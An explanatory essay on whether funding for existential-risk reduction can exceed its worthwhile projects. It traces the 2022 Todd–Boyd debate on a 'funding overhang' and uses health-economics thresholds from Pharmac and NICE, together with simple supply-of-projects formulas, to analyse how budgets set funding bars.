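# Can funding for existential-risk reduction run out of worthwhile projects?

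## The disagreement and its terms

Existential-risk reduction is work meant to lower the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, for instance through an engineered pandemic. Much of its funding comes from a few wealthy donors connected with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. When those donors' fortunes grew quickly around 2020 and 2021, people in the movement began to speak of a "funding overhang", meaning roughly more money than good things to spend it on. In July 2022, two contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, disagreed about whether such a surplus is possible.

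### The exchange of July 2022

Benjamin Todd (2022), in *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'*, objected to the phrase because it suggests a correct amount of funding that donors can overshoot. In his view, more money is always useful, though less so as the amount grows. Todd, a co-founder of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, acknowledged that his own earlier writing had helped to spread the phrase. He now wanted people to talk about whether the "bar", the level of cost-effectiveness at which an opportunity is worth funding, was going up or down.

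Three days later Matt Boyd, a reader of the forum, replied with a comparison from health economics, using the example of Pharmac, the agency that decides which medicines New Zealand pays for. In Boyd's description, such an agency works out what each medicine costs per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a unit equal to one year of life in full health. It ranks the medicines by cost-effectiveness and pays for them from the top until the budget runs out. If some of the medicines left unfunded are still worth buying, Boyd called that a funding constraint. If the agency has bought everything on the list and has money left, he called it a funding overhang. Which of these happens depends on how long the list is, and the list grows only when people think up new projects. Boyd thought an overhang would probably prompt them to think up more.

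Pharmac's own account is similar but less mechanical. The agency runs a cost-utility analysis on each medicine, but Pharmac's *Prioritisation* also describes meetings, four times a year, at which experts weigh wider effects on families, the health system and groups with worse health. The agency doesn't always fund medicines in strict order, since a supplier may offer several in one deal. It also doesn't expect a surplus, because, according to Pharmac's *Priority lists for funding applications*, it expects always to want more medicines than it can afford. Pharmac (2021) counted 102 applications, covering 71 medicines and related products, that it would have funded with a larger budget. By September 2025 there were 115 such applications. Pharmac keeps a separate list of medicines that its advisers recommend declining, for example because they add nothing to existing treatments or may do harm.

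Todd replied by asking Boyd what determines whether something is "worth doing". He wrote that an agency should always be able to find another way to improve health, though at an ever lower return. Boyd agreed. He said that in health the list of desirable things nearly always exceeds the money available, and that the same is likely to hold for existential risk, so there is probably no overhang there. But he added that some worthwhile projects might not be on the list yet.

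Todd put his position most strongly on 15 July, when he wrote that there can never be an overhang in Boyd's sense because the point at which something counts as worthwhile is arbitrary. Suppose that all the worthwhile projects produce 10 utils (imaginary units of good) per dollar. A funder with enough money for all of those can move on to everything that produces at least 1 util per dollar, then to projects at 0.1, then to those at 0.01, "and so on for ever".

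In the final reply of the exchange, Boyd granted that this is true in theory. In practice, he said, the list contains only the small, finite number of items that somebody has put through a formal cost-effectiveness analysis. Nobody knows how worthwhile most other things are, so they aren't considered. Once a funder has paid for everything on the list, it makes sense to pay for more analyses to make the list longer.

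### Why the question arose

The talk of an overhang goes back to an estimate that Todd had published a year earlier. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), he calculated that donors had committed $46.1 billion to the movement's causes, but warned that the total could easily be off by $10 billion. He attributed $22.5 billion to Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, together with Open Philanthropy, which recommends its grants. He attributed another $16.5 billion to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, chiefly Sam Bankman-Fried. He estimated that committed funds had grown by about 37% a year since 2015, while the number of active members had reached about 7,400 and was growing by perhaps 10 to 20% a year. Donors were spending about $420 million a year, or roughly 1% of the committed funds.

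Todd explained what an overhang meant by comparing the income from the money with the cost of employing the people, using inputs he called "semi-made-up".

| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed money | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Income at 2% a year | $200 million | $1,000 million |
| Active members | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Cost of employing 30% of them at $100,000 each | $75 million | $225 million |
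| Overhang per year | $125 million | $775 million |

The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. If donors withdrew 4% a year, which Todd thought reasonable for money they meant to spend within thirty years, the 2021 overhang would be $1,775 million. The calculation also assumes that donors buy only the labour of the movement's own members. Todd pointed out that they could pay outsiders, such as academic researchers, or invest the money and spend it later, so he did not regard the overhang as wasted. He thought it was largest in longtermist work, which includes most existential-risk projects and starts from the view that effects on the far future matter most in at least some important decisions today.

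Within months, Todd regretted the term "funding overhang". In an October 2021 talk, published by 80,000 Hours as *The growth of effective altruism*, he said it made funding sound easy to get, when a project still had to clear a very high bar. Meanwhile, the money had kept growing. Forbes now put Bankman-Fried's fortune above $20 billion, five or six billion more than Todd had allowed for in the summer.

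Then technology shares and cryptocurrencies fell. On 5 July 2022, five days before Todd's post, *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) reported that Open Philanthropy's available assets had shrunk by about 40% since the end of 2021. The movement's total loss was less clear. A commenter under *The 3rd wave of EA is coming* estimated that its funds had almost tripled between 2020 and 2021 and had since lost about half of that gain. In *Dissecting EA’s Balance Sheet*, Ugarte redid Todd's table in 2022 and found a much smaller drop, to $43 billion, because growth in FTX-related money made up for most of Moskovitz's losses. His margin of error was $15 billion either way, and two men held over 80% of the total. He also counted on the FTX Future Fund, a new grant-maker that planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion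 a year.

When Todd wrote that the overhang "seems to have gone away", he was describing a real change of mood, but it rested on uncertain valuations. Sempere (2022), in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*, later put the movement's funds at their peak near $50 billion, including Bankman-Fried's $24 billion. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and his fortune almost entirely disappeared, as Beaty and Gamboa (2022) reported in *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles*. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that the organization would have to be more selective about longtermist grants. The exchange between Todd and Boyd thus took place after the market decline but before the bankruptcy.

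New money may revive the question of whether funding can run out of worthwhile projects. According to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, many people now becoming wealthy at Anthropic, an AI company, are probably thinking about how to give effectively, though nobody knows whether or when the money will arrive.

### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, whereas one that killed a hundred million people, after which civilisation recovered, would be terrible but not existential. People who compare projects in this field often measure each project's effect in basis points. A basis point is 0.01 percentage points of existential risk, so a project that cut the risk from 10% to 9.99% would reduce it by one basis point.

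Cost-effectiveness is the good done per dollar, which in this field usually means existential risk averted per dollar. Its inverse is the price of a basis point, the dollars a funder spends for each basis point averted. A project that costs $100 million and averts two basis points has a price of $50 million per basis point. Writers use different units. In a comment under Todd's post, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt very roughly valued extra funding at "100 nanodooms averted" per million dollars. If a nanodoom is a one-in-a-billion chance of existential catastrophe, his figure comes to $1 billion per basis point.

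A league table is a list of assessed projects ranked by cost-effectiveness. Here is an invented one with four entries.

| Project | Cost | Risk averted | Price of a basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | 4 basis points | $25 million |
| B | $100 million | 2 basis points | $50 million |
| C | $100 million | 1 basis point | $100 million |
| D | $100 million | 0.5 basis points | $200 million |

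A funder with $300 million to spend in total pays for A, B and C. Its last dollar, meaning the least cost-effective dollar it expects ever to spend, goes to C. That dollar sets the funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which the funder still pays for a project. Here the bar is one basis point per $100 million, and D falls below it. With $400 million the funder can afford D as well, and the bar drops to half a basis point per $100 million. A lower bar means a higher price per basis point, which is easy to get backwards when one author writes about bars and another about prices.

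With $500 million, the funder can pay for every project in the table and have $100 million left. Todd would reply that there must be some project E, at $400 million per basis point or worse, and that the funder can lower its bar again to pay for it. Boyd would reply that nobody has assessed E, so the funder doesn't know whether it is worth anything and should spend some of the money finding out. The funder also has an outside option, meaning the best use of the money other than funding existential-risk projects now. This might be buying mosquito nets to prevent malaria, or investing the $100 million and waiting.

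### Two meanings of "overhang"

Boyd defines an overhang in the absolute sense, in which every worthwhile project is funded and money remains. Todd meant the same thing when he told Boyd that no such surplus could exist. But other people had been using the word differently. A few hours after Todd published his post, Cotton-Barratt (2022) wrote in *What I mean by "funding overhang"* that it had surprised him. He pictured a stream of people willing to do projects, a stream of money to pay for them, and a process that matches the two. In this matching sense, there is a funding overhang when significantly more money turns up for good projects than there are people to carry them out.

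An overhang in the matching sense doesn't show whether worthwhile projects have run out, since hundreds may be waiting for somebody competent to lead them. It also doesn't make money worthless. In the comments under Todd's post, Cotton-Barratt distinguished the immediate value of another dollar, meaning the extra work it gets done now, from its value all things considered, which includes its use in later years. He was content to treat the immediate value as about zero for some longtermist work in 2022, but thought it badly wrong to treat the overall value that way.

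Todd accepted that this pointed at something real, but preferred to call it being "less funding constrained", which sounds more like a matter of degree. His post allows two possible uses of "overhang": for a sudden rise in funding that has lowered the bar, or for a time when skills that complement money have become much more valuable. The second is close to Cotton-Barratt's meaning, as is Todd's own 2021 calculation, which compares money with people and doesn't estimate how many projects are left. His claim that there can never be an overhang therefore applies to the absolute sense, and someone can accept it and still believe that longtermist funders had more money in 2022 than they could find people to use.

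Shortages of money also take two forms. Cotton-Barratt describes a "labour overhang", the reverse of a funding overhang, in which many more qualified people turn up than there is money to support, and most of them leave to do something else. He thought many academic fields were like this, with too many people competing for doctoral places and professorships. Boyd's funding constraint is a surplus of good projects for which there is no money, regardless of who might run them. GiveWell, which evaluates charities mainly in global health, came close to that position in the same month as the exchange. Berger and Favaloro expected it to find at least $600 million of opportunities in 2022 that were at least eight times as cost-effective as giving cash to the global poor. In *An update on GiveWell’s funding projections*, GiveWell expected to receive $500 to $600 million, partly because Open Philanthropy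 had cut its contribution from a tentative $500 million to $350 million. That gap was in global health, where Todd had never been confident that there was an overhang, and it is not evidence of a similar gap in existential risk.

Setting aside the matching sense, Todd and Boyd still disagree on three questions. The first is whether the funding bar is arbitrary, so that a funder can always lower it, or whether something such as the outside option sets a level below which it shouldn't go. The second is whether a large enough budget could fund every worthwhile existential-risk project. The third is how many of those projects are on funders' current lists.

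## How a ranked list and a budget set the funding bar

When Todd and Boyd talked about a bar, they both had in mind a procedure in which the funder ranks projects by cost-effectiveness and pays for them from the top down until the money runs out. Whether the resulting bar is arbitrary depends on which parts of this procedure the funder is free to choose. Economists worked out the logic half a century ago, and health services have argued about how to apply it ever since.

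### The ranking rule

Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1973), in *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation*, considered a government agency that has a fixed budget and a list of independent projects. The agency may choose as many projects as it likes provided it doesn't overspend, and it wants the largest total benefit. Write b for a project's benefit, c for its cost, f for the fraction of it that the agency carries out (from 0 to 1), and R for the budget. The agency's problem is then to

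maximise f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + f₃b₃ + …

subject to f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + … ≤ R.

The solution depends on a number, λ, which Weinstein and Zeckhauser call the critical ratio. The agency funds every project whose ratio of benefit to cost is above λ and none whose ratio is below it. If a project's ratio equals λ, the agency funds just enough of it to use up the budget. Weinstein and Zeckhauser's example has five projects and a budget of 70.

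| Project | Benefit | Cost | Benefit per unit of cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 4.0 | Fund |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | Fund |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 2.0 | Fund two-thirds |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | Reject |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 | Reject |

The total benefit is 180 and the critical ratio is 2. No other way of spending the 70 can do better, because it would move money from projects that yield at least 2 per unit to projects that yield at most 2.

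Economists call the critical ratio, or funding bar, the shadow price of the budget. It is the extra benefit the agency would get from one more unit of money. With a budget of 71, the agency could pay for another thirtieth of project 2 and gain 2 more units of benefit.

Weinstein and Zeckhauser also showed that the agency could reach the same result without looking at its budget. If it knew that λ was 2, it could judge each project alone and accept any whose benefit was more than twice its cost. Grant-makers use a bar in much this way when applications arrive one at a time and they can't compare them all. But this works only if the number came from the right budget and the right list.

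Todd wrote that people in effective altruism would ideally rank every opportunity they will face over several decades and spend all their money in that order. Nobody has such a list, so a funder's bar in any year depends partly on a forecast of how much money will come in later and which projects will turn up.

### Four projects and three budgets

Suppose a funder has a list of four projects, can fund all or part of each, and measures their value in made-up units of good.

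| Project | Cost | Units per $1 million | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | 8 | 80 |
| B | $20 million | 4 | 80 |
| C | $30 million | 1 | 30 |
| D | $40 million | 0.2 | 8 |

The bar then depends on the budget.

| Budget | Projects funded | Total units | Units from the last $1 million (the bar) | Units from the next $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | A, B | 160 | 4 | 1 |
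| $60 million | A, B, C | 190 | 1 | 0.2 |
| $100 million | A, B, C, D | 198 | 0.2 | Nothing on the list |

The last two columns differ because each of these budgets is exactly enough to finish funding a project. With $45 million, the funder would be halfway through funding project C, and the last million spent and the next million would each yield 1 unit.

Two people who disagree about which projects are worthwhile will still calculate the same bars from these tables, but they will disagree about whether any money is left over. The surplus is the budget minus the cost of all worthwhile projects, so calculating it requires a standard for what is worthwhile. Suppose the budget is $60 million. If one person requires at least 4 units per $1 million, only A and B qualify. Together they cost $30 million, which leaves $30 million. If the other person requires only 1 unit per $1 million, C also qualifies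 and nothing is left over.

If she has no better use for her $30 million than C, leaving it in the bank means losing 30 units of good. If she knows of something outside the list that yields 4 units per $1 million, she can get 120 units from the same money and is right to turn C down. Her standard is therefore justified only if she has a better option outside the list, or some other reason to think that 1 unit per $1 million isn't worth having.

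The bar is the cost-effectiveness of the least cost-effective project funded, not the average. At $60 million the average is about 3.2 units per $1 million. C falls far below that, but the funder should still pay for it because every better project is already funded. The NZ Herald reported that Pharmac had paid an average of $45,454 per QALY for newly funded drugs in 2011/12, $37,037 in 2012/13 and $35,714 in 2013/14. Pharmac's director of operations, Sarah Fitt, told the newspaper that individual drugs could be well above or below the average. Unless every drug in a year was equally good value, the least cost-effective one cost more per QALY than that year's average, and that drug would indicate the bar.

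### Indivisible projects and rival versions

Weinstein and Zeckhauser assumed that an agency can pay for any fraction of a project and get the same fraction of the benefit. Often it can't, since two-thirds of a laboratory may be useless. If the agency in their example had to fund whole projects, it could get at most 160 units of benefit for its 70, instead of 180. It could reach 160 by funding projects 4, 3 and 1, or by funding projects 3 and 2. No single cut-off would produce either choice, because the first accepts a project with a ratio of 1 while rejecting one with a ratio of 2, and the second rejects project 4, the most cost-effective on the list.

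Indivisible projects can also leave money unspent. A funder with $40 million and the list from A to D would pay for A and B and then have $10 million, too little for C. If C is worthwhile, this isn't an overhang in the absolute sense, because the funder would pay for C if it had another $20 million. The problem is smaller when each project is small compared with the budget. A foundation that makes hundreds of small grants can rank them and lose very little, but one considering a $100 million project with $150 million to spend should compare whole packages of projects.

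When a project comes in two sizes, a funder should judge the larger one by what the extra money adds. Suppose A also comes in a larger version that costs $30 million and yields 140 units. Moving from the small version to the large one costs another $20 million and adds 60 units, or 3 per $1 million, which is below the bar of 4. A funder with $30 million should therefore choose the small version and B, which together yield 160 units, even though the larger version's average of about 4.7 units per $1 million is better than B's 4. With $60 million, the bar is lower and the larger version becomes the better choice.

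Health economists make the same correction with the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, which divides a treatment's extra cost by the extra health it produces, both measured against whatever patients would otherwise receive.

Projects may also overlap. If two guard against the same danger, the second is worth less once the first is running, so the funder has to re-estimate its value before ranking it.

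### Thresholds in health care

Health agencies usually state their cut-off as a maximum cost per QALY, which they call a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the bar, as raising the price of a basis point does, because less cost-effective options then qualify.

*Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds in Health Care* (Culyer, 2015) explains the ranking rule with a bookshelf. Each treatment is a book whose height is the health it produces per dollar and whose thickness is its total cost. The books are arranged by height, with the tallest on the left. A health service takes books from the left until it has spent its budget, and the height of the last book it takes is the threshold. Culyer called any other threshold "arbitrary and harmful to health".

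His reasons apply equally to projects A to D. If a funder has $60 million and accepts anything that yields at least 0.2 units per $1 million, all four projects qualify, but they cost $100 million in total and the cut-off gives the funder no way to choose among them. In the worst case, it would fund D and two-thirds of C and get 28 units instead of 190. If it requires at least 4 units per $1 million, it leaves $30 million unspent and loses the 30 units that C would have produced.

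Culyer thought that poor countries were making the more generous of these mistakes, accepting treatments that cost too much for the health they gained. Under a World Health Organization guideline, a treatment was relatively cost-effective if it averted a disability-adjusted life year, roughly a lost year of healthy life, for less than three times a country's annual income per person. For Tanzania that came to $7,300. Culyer cited an estimate that Tanzania could plausibly afford only between $45 and $912. Many children in poor countries were still not getting the rotavirus vaccine, which one study of sub-Saharan Africa estimated would cost $43 per year of healthy life. The guideline was based on national income, and Tanzania's health budget was far too small to pay for every treatment that met it.

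#### Pharmac

Pharmac avoids the problem by not setting a threshold. *PHARMAC has no cost-effectiveness threshold* (2012), a letter in the *New Zealand Medical Journal*, explained that the agency has a fixed budget, and that a threshold is incompatible with keeping to a budget and getting the most health from it. The letter added that cost-effectiveness was only one of nine criteria, so outsiders couldn't work out a threshold from past decisions. Pharmac also keeps the order of its ranking secret.

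Another reason Fitt gave the *Herald* was that a threshold would limit Pharmac's ability to reach agreements with suppliers. A company that knows the highest price an agency will accept has little reason to offer a lower one. In Weinstein and Zeckhauser's problem, costs are fixed before the agency calculates its critical ratio, but suppliers who know the ratio may change their prices.

However, NZIER (2025), an economics consultancy, argued that a fixed budget for medicines keeps the health system from reaching the best mix of medicines and other services. Any funder that divides its money into separate pots faces the same problem. Each pot has its own bar, and if one bar is higher than another, the funder could do more good by moving money to the pot with the higher bar. Culyer recommended using such differences between thresholds to guide where money goes.

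#### Should the budget or the value of health set the threshold?

In England, the argument has been partly about who should set the threshold. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which treatments the National Health Service should provide, but Parliament sets the health service's budget. Culyer, McCabe and colleagues (2007), in *Searching for a threshold, not setting one*, argued that once Parliament has set the budget, the available treatments determine the threshold. If NICE chose the threshold, it would in effect be choosing the budget, which is Parliament's job.

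They thought NICE should search for the threshold that Parliament's budget already implied. It could find the least cost-effective treatments that the health service provides and the most cost-effective ones that it doesn't, then replace the first group with the second until no further swap would improve health. In practice, NICE had looked almost entirely at new treatments and rarely at old ones that the health service might drop.

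The rival approach bases the threshold on what health is worth. Researchers might ask people how much they would pay for an extra year of healthy life and use the answer. *Searching for a threshold not so NICE*, a letter in reply to Culyer and his co-authors, argued that the community's voice should in some way set the threshold. Culyer and his colleagues had already written that such values are irrelevant to NICE unless it also sets the budget.

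If people value a QALY at £30,000 and the health service can produce one for £13,000, Parliament has a good reason to give the health service more money. But NICE still has no reason to approve a medicine at £30,000 per QALY out of the existing budget, because the same money would produce more than two QALYs elsewhere. Sculpher (2011), in *Methods to Estimate the Cost Effectiveness Threshold for the NHS*, likewise distinguished the threshold for a system with a constrained budget from the one for a system that can draw on money freely. The two thresholds are equal only if the government has already expanded the budget until the last QALY costs what people think it is worth.

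In private philanthropy, a grant-maker with a fixed yearly allocation for existential risk is in NICE's position and should set its bar according to the budget. Its donors are in Parliament's position because they can raise or lower the allocation. To make that decision, they do need a view about what reducing existential risk is worth compared with other uses of their money.

#### Estimating the threshold

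Karl Claxton and colleagues tried to measure the threshold that the health service's budget implies. Culyer described their method as linking differences in spending across 23 programme budgets to differences in deaths and, with some further assumptions, to QALYs. Their central estimate for 2008 spending was £12,936 per QALY, below the range of £20,000 to £30,000 that NICE was then using.

They did not quite measure the last book on Culyer's shelf, because the health service inherited many of its treatments from earlier decisions, and managers may cut whatever is easiest to cut when a new medicine takes up money. Culyer called the resulting figure a "second best" threshold. Suppose the funder with $60 million had left out B and spent the money on A, C and half of D. A new project that yields 0.5 units per $1 million would fall below the ideal bar of 1, but replacing D with it would still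 be an improvement, though replacing D with B would do much more good. A funder with a poor portfolio therefore has a lower effective bar for new projects than the ideal ranking would set.

*Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, a 2026 commentary, criticised the estimate, noting that the same research group's published figures run from about £6,000 to £13,000 per QALY. It also disputed two assumptions that others make when they use these figures: that the health service's budget is strictly fixed, and that managers facing higher medicine costs would cut services of average value instead of looking for those of lowest value. If managers did cut the lowest-value services, new medicines would displace less health than the estimates imply.

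#### NICE's threshold now

NICE now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY for most new medicines, and £100,000 to £300,000 for treatments for ultra-rare diseases. It expects the higher standard range to let it approve three to five medicines a year beyond the 70 or so treatments it already recommends. The government ordered the change from April 2026 after a trade deal with the United States. According to the BMJ Group, the deal also exempted British medicines and medical devices from American tariffs for three years.

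Elected ministers chose the new threshold, which answers the complaint that NICE had no authority to set it, but a threshold still implies a budget. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, objected that the government had offered no evidence about what the health service gives up when it pays for a new medicine. They estimated that the health service produces a QALY for about £13,000. At that cost, a medicine just within the new range, producing 1,000 QALYs for £35 million, displaces care that would have produced about 2,700. They also expected companies to raise their prices towards the new limit.

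The 2026 commentary defended the government's freedom to weigh health against other goods, such as exports and investment in research. It noted that AstraZeneca had paused a £200 million expansion in Cambridge in September 2025 and announced £300 million of British investment after the deal. That is a reason for the threshold, but it is unrelated to how many QALYs the health service can buy. The commentary also mentioned that the health department uses £15,000 per QALY in its own impact assessments. The government is therefore willing to pay drug companies roughly twice what its own officials think it costs the health service to produce the same health. Anyone who thinks the industrial benefits justify the difference has to argue for that separately.

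### Todd's argument, premise by premise

Todd's claim that there can never be an overhang in the absolute sense can be set out as follows.

1. A funder has an overhang only if it has paid for every worthwhile project and still has money.
2. However much a funder has spent, some project that it hasn't paid for would still do some good per dollar.
3. Nothing apart from the budget determines which projects are worthwhile, so the funder can always lower its standard to include the next one.
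4. Therefore a funder with money left always has a worthwhile project to spend it on, and never has an overhang.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premise 1 is simply Boyd's definition.

#### Does the supply of useful projects never end?

Premise 2 needs to be stronger than it looks, because Todd's argument requires the total cost of useful projects to be larger than any budget. The yields in his example never reach zero, but an endless series of projects can still have a limited total cost. Suppose the projects at 10 utils cost $100 million, those at 1 util cost $50 million, and those at 0.1 cost $25 million, with the cost halving at each further step. The entire series costs $200 million, so a funder with $300 million would have $100 million left over. For the practical question, useful projects only need to cost more than actual funders have, but somebody would have to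 check whether they do.

Existential risk can't fall below zero, which limits the total good that funding can do, but this limit doesn't refute Todd. If a funder spent $1 million at each of his steps, the total would approach about 11.1 million utils without ever reaching it. Funders could keep reducing the remaining risk forever, by smaller and smaller amounts.

Health care supports the modest version of the premise. Pharmac's waiting list shows that its present budget can't cover every useful medicine, and Culyer thought one would have to go far along his shelf of treatments to find any that do no good. But the shelf does eventually reach those, and after them come treatments that harm patients. Boyd's last reply raises a different difficulty, which is that a funder has trouble telling a useful project from a useless one if nobody has assessed them.

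#### Does only the budget decide what is worthwhile?

Premise 3 can mean two things, depending on the meaning of "worthwhile". If it means "at or above the bar", a funder who follows the ranking rule can never run out of worthwhile projects, but only by definition. A funder with $30 million would also have paid for everything above its bar of 4, so by the same definition it could never be short of money. We can't infer from this how many good projects exist.

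Alternatively, "worthwhile" might mean "does any good at all". This makes the argument more interesting, but it sets the bar at zero benefit, whatever the budget. The conclusion then depends on whether useful projects ever run out.

A funder should also set its bar above zero if it has a better use for the money. If the funder with $100 million could get 0.5 units per $1 million from something outside its list, it should pay for A, B and C and spend the remaining $40 million elsewhere, which would yield 20 units instead of the 8 from D. By that standard, the funder would run out of worthwhile projects on its list with $40 million left, even though D would do some good.

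Pharmac makes this kind of judgement when it keeps a separate list of medicines that it would fund only if they were cost neutral or saved money. It evidently doesn't think these are worth paying extra for. A company could get one funded by cutting the price, but Pharmac wouldn't fund it just because its own budget had grown.

The budget and the ranked list together set the bar, so it isn't arbitrary. With $60 million and projects A to D, the bar is 1 unit per $1 million, regardless of anyone's opinion of project C. Todd is right that a funder could pick any cut-off, and that the size of the surplus would change with the choice. But a funder who wants to stop at 4 units per $1 million needs a reason beyond the budget and the list, such as a better use for the money in global health or in later years.

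## How far the bar moves when money rises or falls

When its budget grows, a funder moves further down its ranked list of projects, and its bar falls. How far it falls depends on how much money the next projects can use. If hundreds of projects just below the bar are nearly as good as those just above it, a funder could double its budget and barely lower the bar, but the same increase would lower it much further if there were only a few such projects.

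### A formula for the supply of projects

Let b be a level of cost-effectiveness, for instance basis points averted per $100 million. Suppose that projects at least as cost-effective as b can use S(b) dollars between them, where

S(b) = S₀ × (b₀/b)^a.

Here b₀ is a reference level, S₀ is the money that projects at or above that level can use, and a is a positive number that describes how quickly the supply grows as the bar falls. A funder with a total budget of M pays for projects from the top and stops when S(b) equals M. Solving for b gives its bar:

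b = b₀ × (S₀/M)^(1/a).

Ten times the money therefore lowers the bar by a factor of 10^(1/a).

| a | Room for money if the bar halves | Fall in the bar if money doubles | Fall in the bar if money grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as much | 1.4-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 2-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 4-fold | 100-fold |

Suppose a funder with $1 billion has a bar of one basis point of existential risk averted per $100 million, and its budget then grows to $10 billion. Its last $100 million would avert about 0.32 basis points if a is 2, 0.1 if a is 1, and 0.01 if a is 0.5. A tenfold budget cut would raise the bar by the same factors.

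The bar depends on S₀ as well as M. If researchers find enough new projects to double S₀ while the budget also doubles, the bar stays where it was. So if the bar holds steady while funding grows, the list of projects may be growing just as fast.

Returns are logarithmic when a is 1. The bar is then inversely proportional to the budget, and the total good done rises with the logarithm of the money spent. Each doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion.

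The formula can't settle whether useful projects ever run out, because it assumes they don't. S(b) grows without limit as b approaches zero, so anyone who uses the formula at every budget already accepts premise 2 of Todd's argument.

### Why returns might be logarithmic

In 2014, Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" in two essays for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Cotton-Barratt imagined a field of many separate problems whose difficulty varies enormously. In this field, about as many problems cost between $1 million and $10 million to solve as cost between $10 million and $100 million, and the harder ones are no more valuable to solve. People who start with the easiest problems therefore have to spend about ten times as much on the second group to get the same benefit as they got from the first.

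One of Cotton-Barratt's examples has 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes 1 unit of effort, and each of the others takes 5% more than the last. If people solve them in order, the next problem takes about 11 units after they have put in 200, and about 51 units after 1,000. After five times as much effort, another unit is worth a little over a fifth as much, which is nearly what logarithmic returns predict. Cotton-Barratt also considered people who know nothing about which problems are easy and so put equal effort into every unsolved one.

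| Units spent | Problems solved, easiest first | Problems solved, equal effort on all |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 58 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 81 |
| 2,610 | 100 | 100 |

Real funders know something about difficulty but not everything, so their results should lie between the two columns. With equal effort, returns fall more slowly than logarithmically towards the end, because people can concentrate on fewer and fewer problems. Cotton-Barratt doubted that this happens much in practice, because work in a field usually raises new questions. In either case, all 100 problems are solved after 2,610 units, and further effort achieves nothing. Boyd had this kind of finite list in mind. Cotton-Barratt also warned that the approximation can fail near the beginning and end of a field.

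As evidence, Cotton-Barratt cited the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources spent on science grow exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, but so would other things, and Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that a similar pattern in American drug approvals may have several causes. He also cited Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that in mature fields the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors, but in new fields it grew with the square root.

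Square-root returns correspond to a = 2 in the supply formula. If existential-risk reduction is still a young field, its bar might fall more slowly than it would under logarithmic returns. But Cotton-Barratt wasn't sure that counting contributors is a good way to measure progress, and none of his data came from work on existential risk. Logarithmic returns are a reasonable assumption for someone who knows little about a field, but not when the costs are known. For example, raising the budget for a pandemic vaccine from $1 million to $2 million achieves almost nothing if distributing it will cost billions.

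### Heavy-tailed cost-effectiveness

The supply formula also follows from a common belief in effective altruism that opportunities are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are many times better than the rest. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes a Pareto distribution, or power law, in which each doubling of cost-effectiveness reduces the money that can be spent above that level by the same proportion. If a funder takes the best opportunities first, the bar is proportional to M^(-1/a). A smaller a means a heavier tail and a bar that falls faster once the funder has paid for the exceptional projects.

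According to the same essay, Open Philanthropy modelled GiveWell's returns in 2021 with an exponent of 0.375. That makes *a* about 2.7, so ten times the money would lower GiveWell's bar by a factor of only 2.4. Open Philanthropy assumed logarithmic returns by default for its grants. The bar plausibly falls more slowly in global health, where a charity can buy another million mosquito nets, than in research, where the next good project may need a new idea and someone able to pursue it.

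In the comments under the essay, Cotton-Barratt thought a power law might suit research funding, since a funder who advertised could find a lot of mediocre research to pay for, but he was less sure that it described the search for important breakthroughs. He also suggested that if other funders have already taken the best opportunities, the top remaining ones should all be about equally good, so a newcomer could spend a lot before its bar moved much. The exchange established that his 2014 example is mathematically the same as the power law with a = 1, but did not settle what a should be for any particular cause.

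Another commenter noticed that if a is 1 or less, the formula implies that the first dollars spent do an infinite amount of good. So the formula can't be right at the top of the list, even if it works well in the middle.

In *Small donors can still have a significant impact* (2021), written during the boom, Todd instead assumed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of cost-effectiveness follows a bell curve. He used it to argue that GiveWell should find many more opportunities at five times the value of cash than at ten times. Under this assumption, a is large near the top of the list and shrinks as the funder works down it, so extra money barely lowers the bar at first, but the same percentage increase later lowers it much more.

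### Why logarithmic returns can't last forever

Suppose funders could avert at most 1,000 basis points (10 percentage points) of existential risk, and each doubling of their money averts 100. After ten doublings, no avertable risk is left, so an eleventh can't avert another 100. The same problem arises whenever a stays at 1 or above. It arises sooner if a is 2, because each doubling then averts about 1.4 times as much as the one before.

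The general argument requires only a ranked list of projects and a limit on how much risk money can remove. Because the funder pays for the best projects first, every dollar in the second half of a budget M averts at least b, the cost-effectiveness of the last dollar. That half therefore averts at least b × M/2. As the budget keeps doubling, the risk averted by each doubling must eventually shrink towards zero, or the total would pass the limit. So b × M must also shrink towards zero, which means that the bar falls faster than in inverse proportion to the money. In the supply formula, a must eventually drop below 1.

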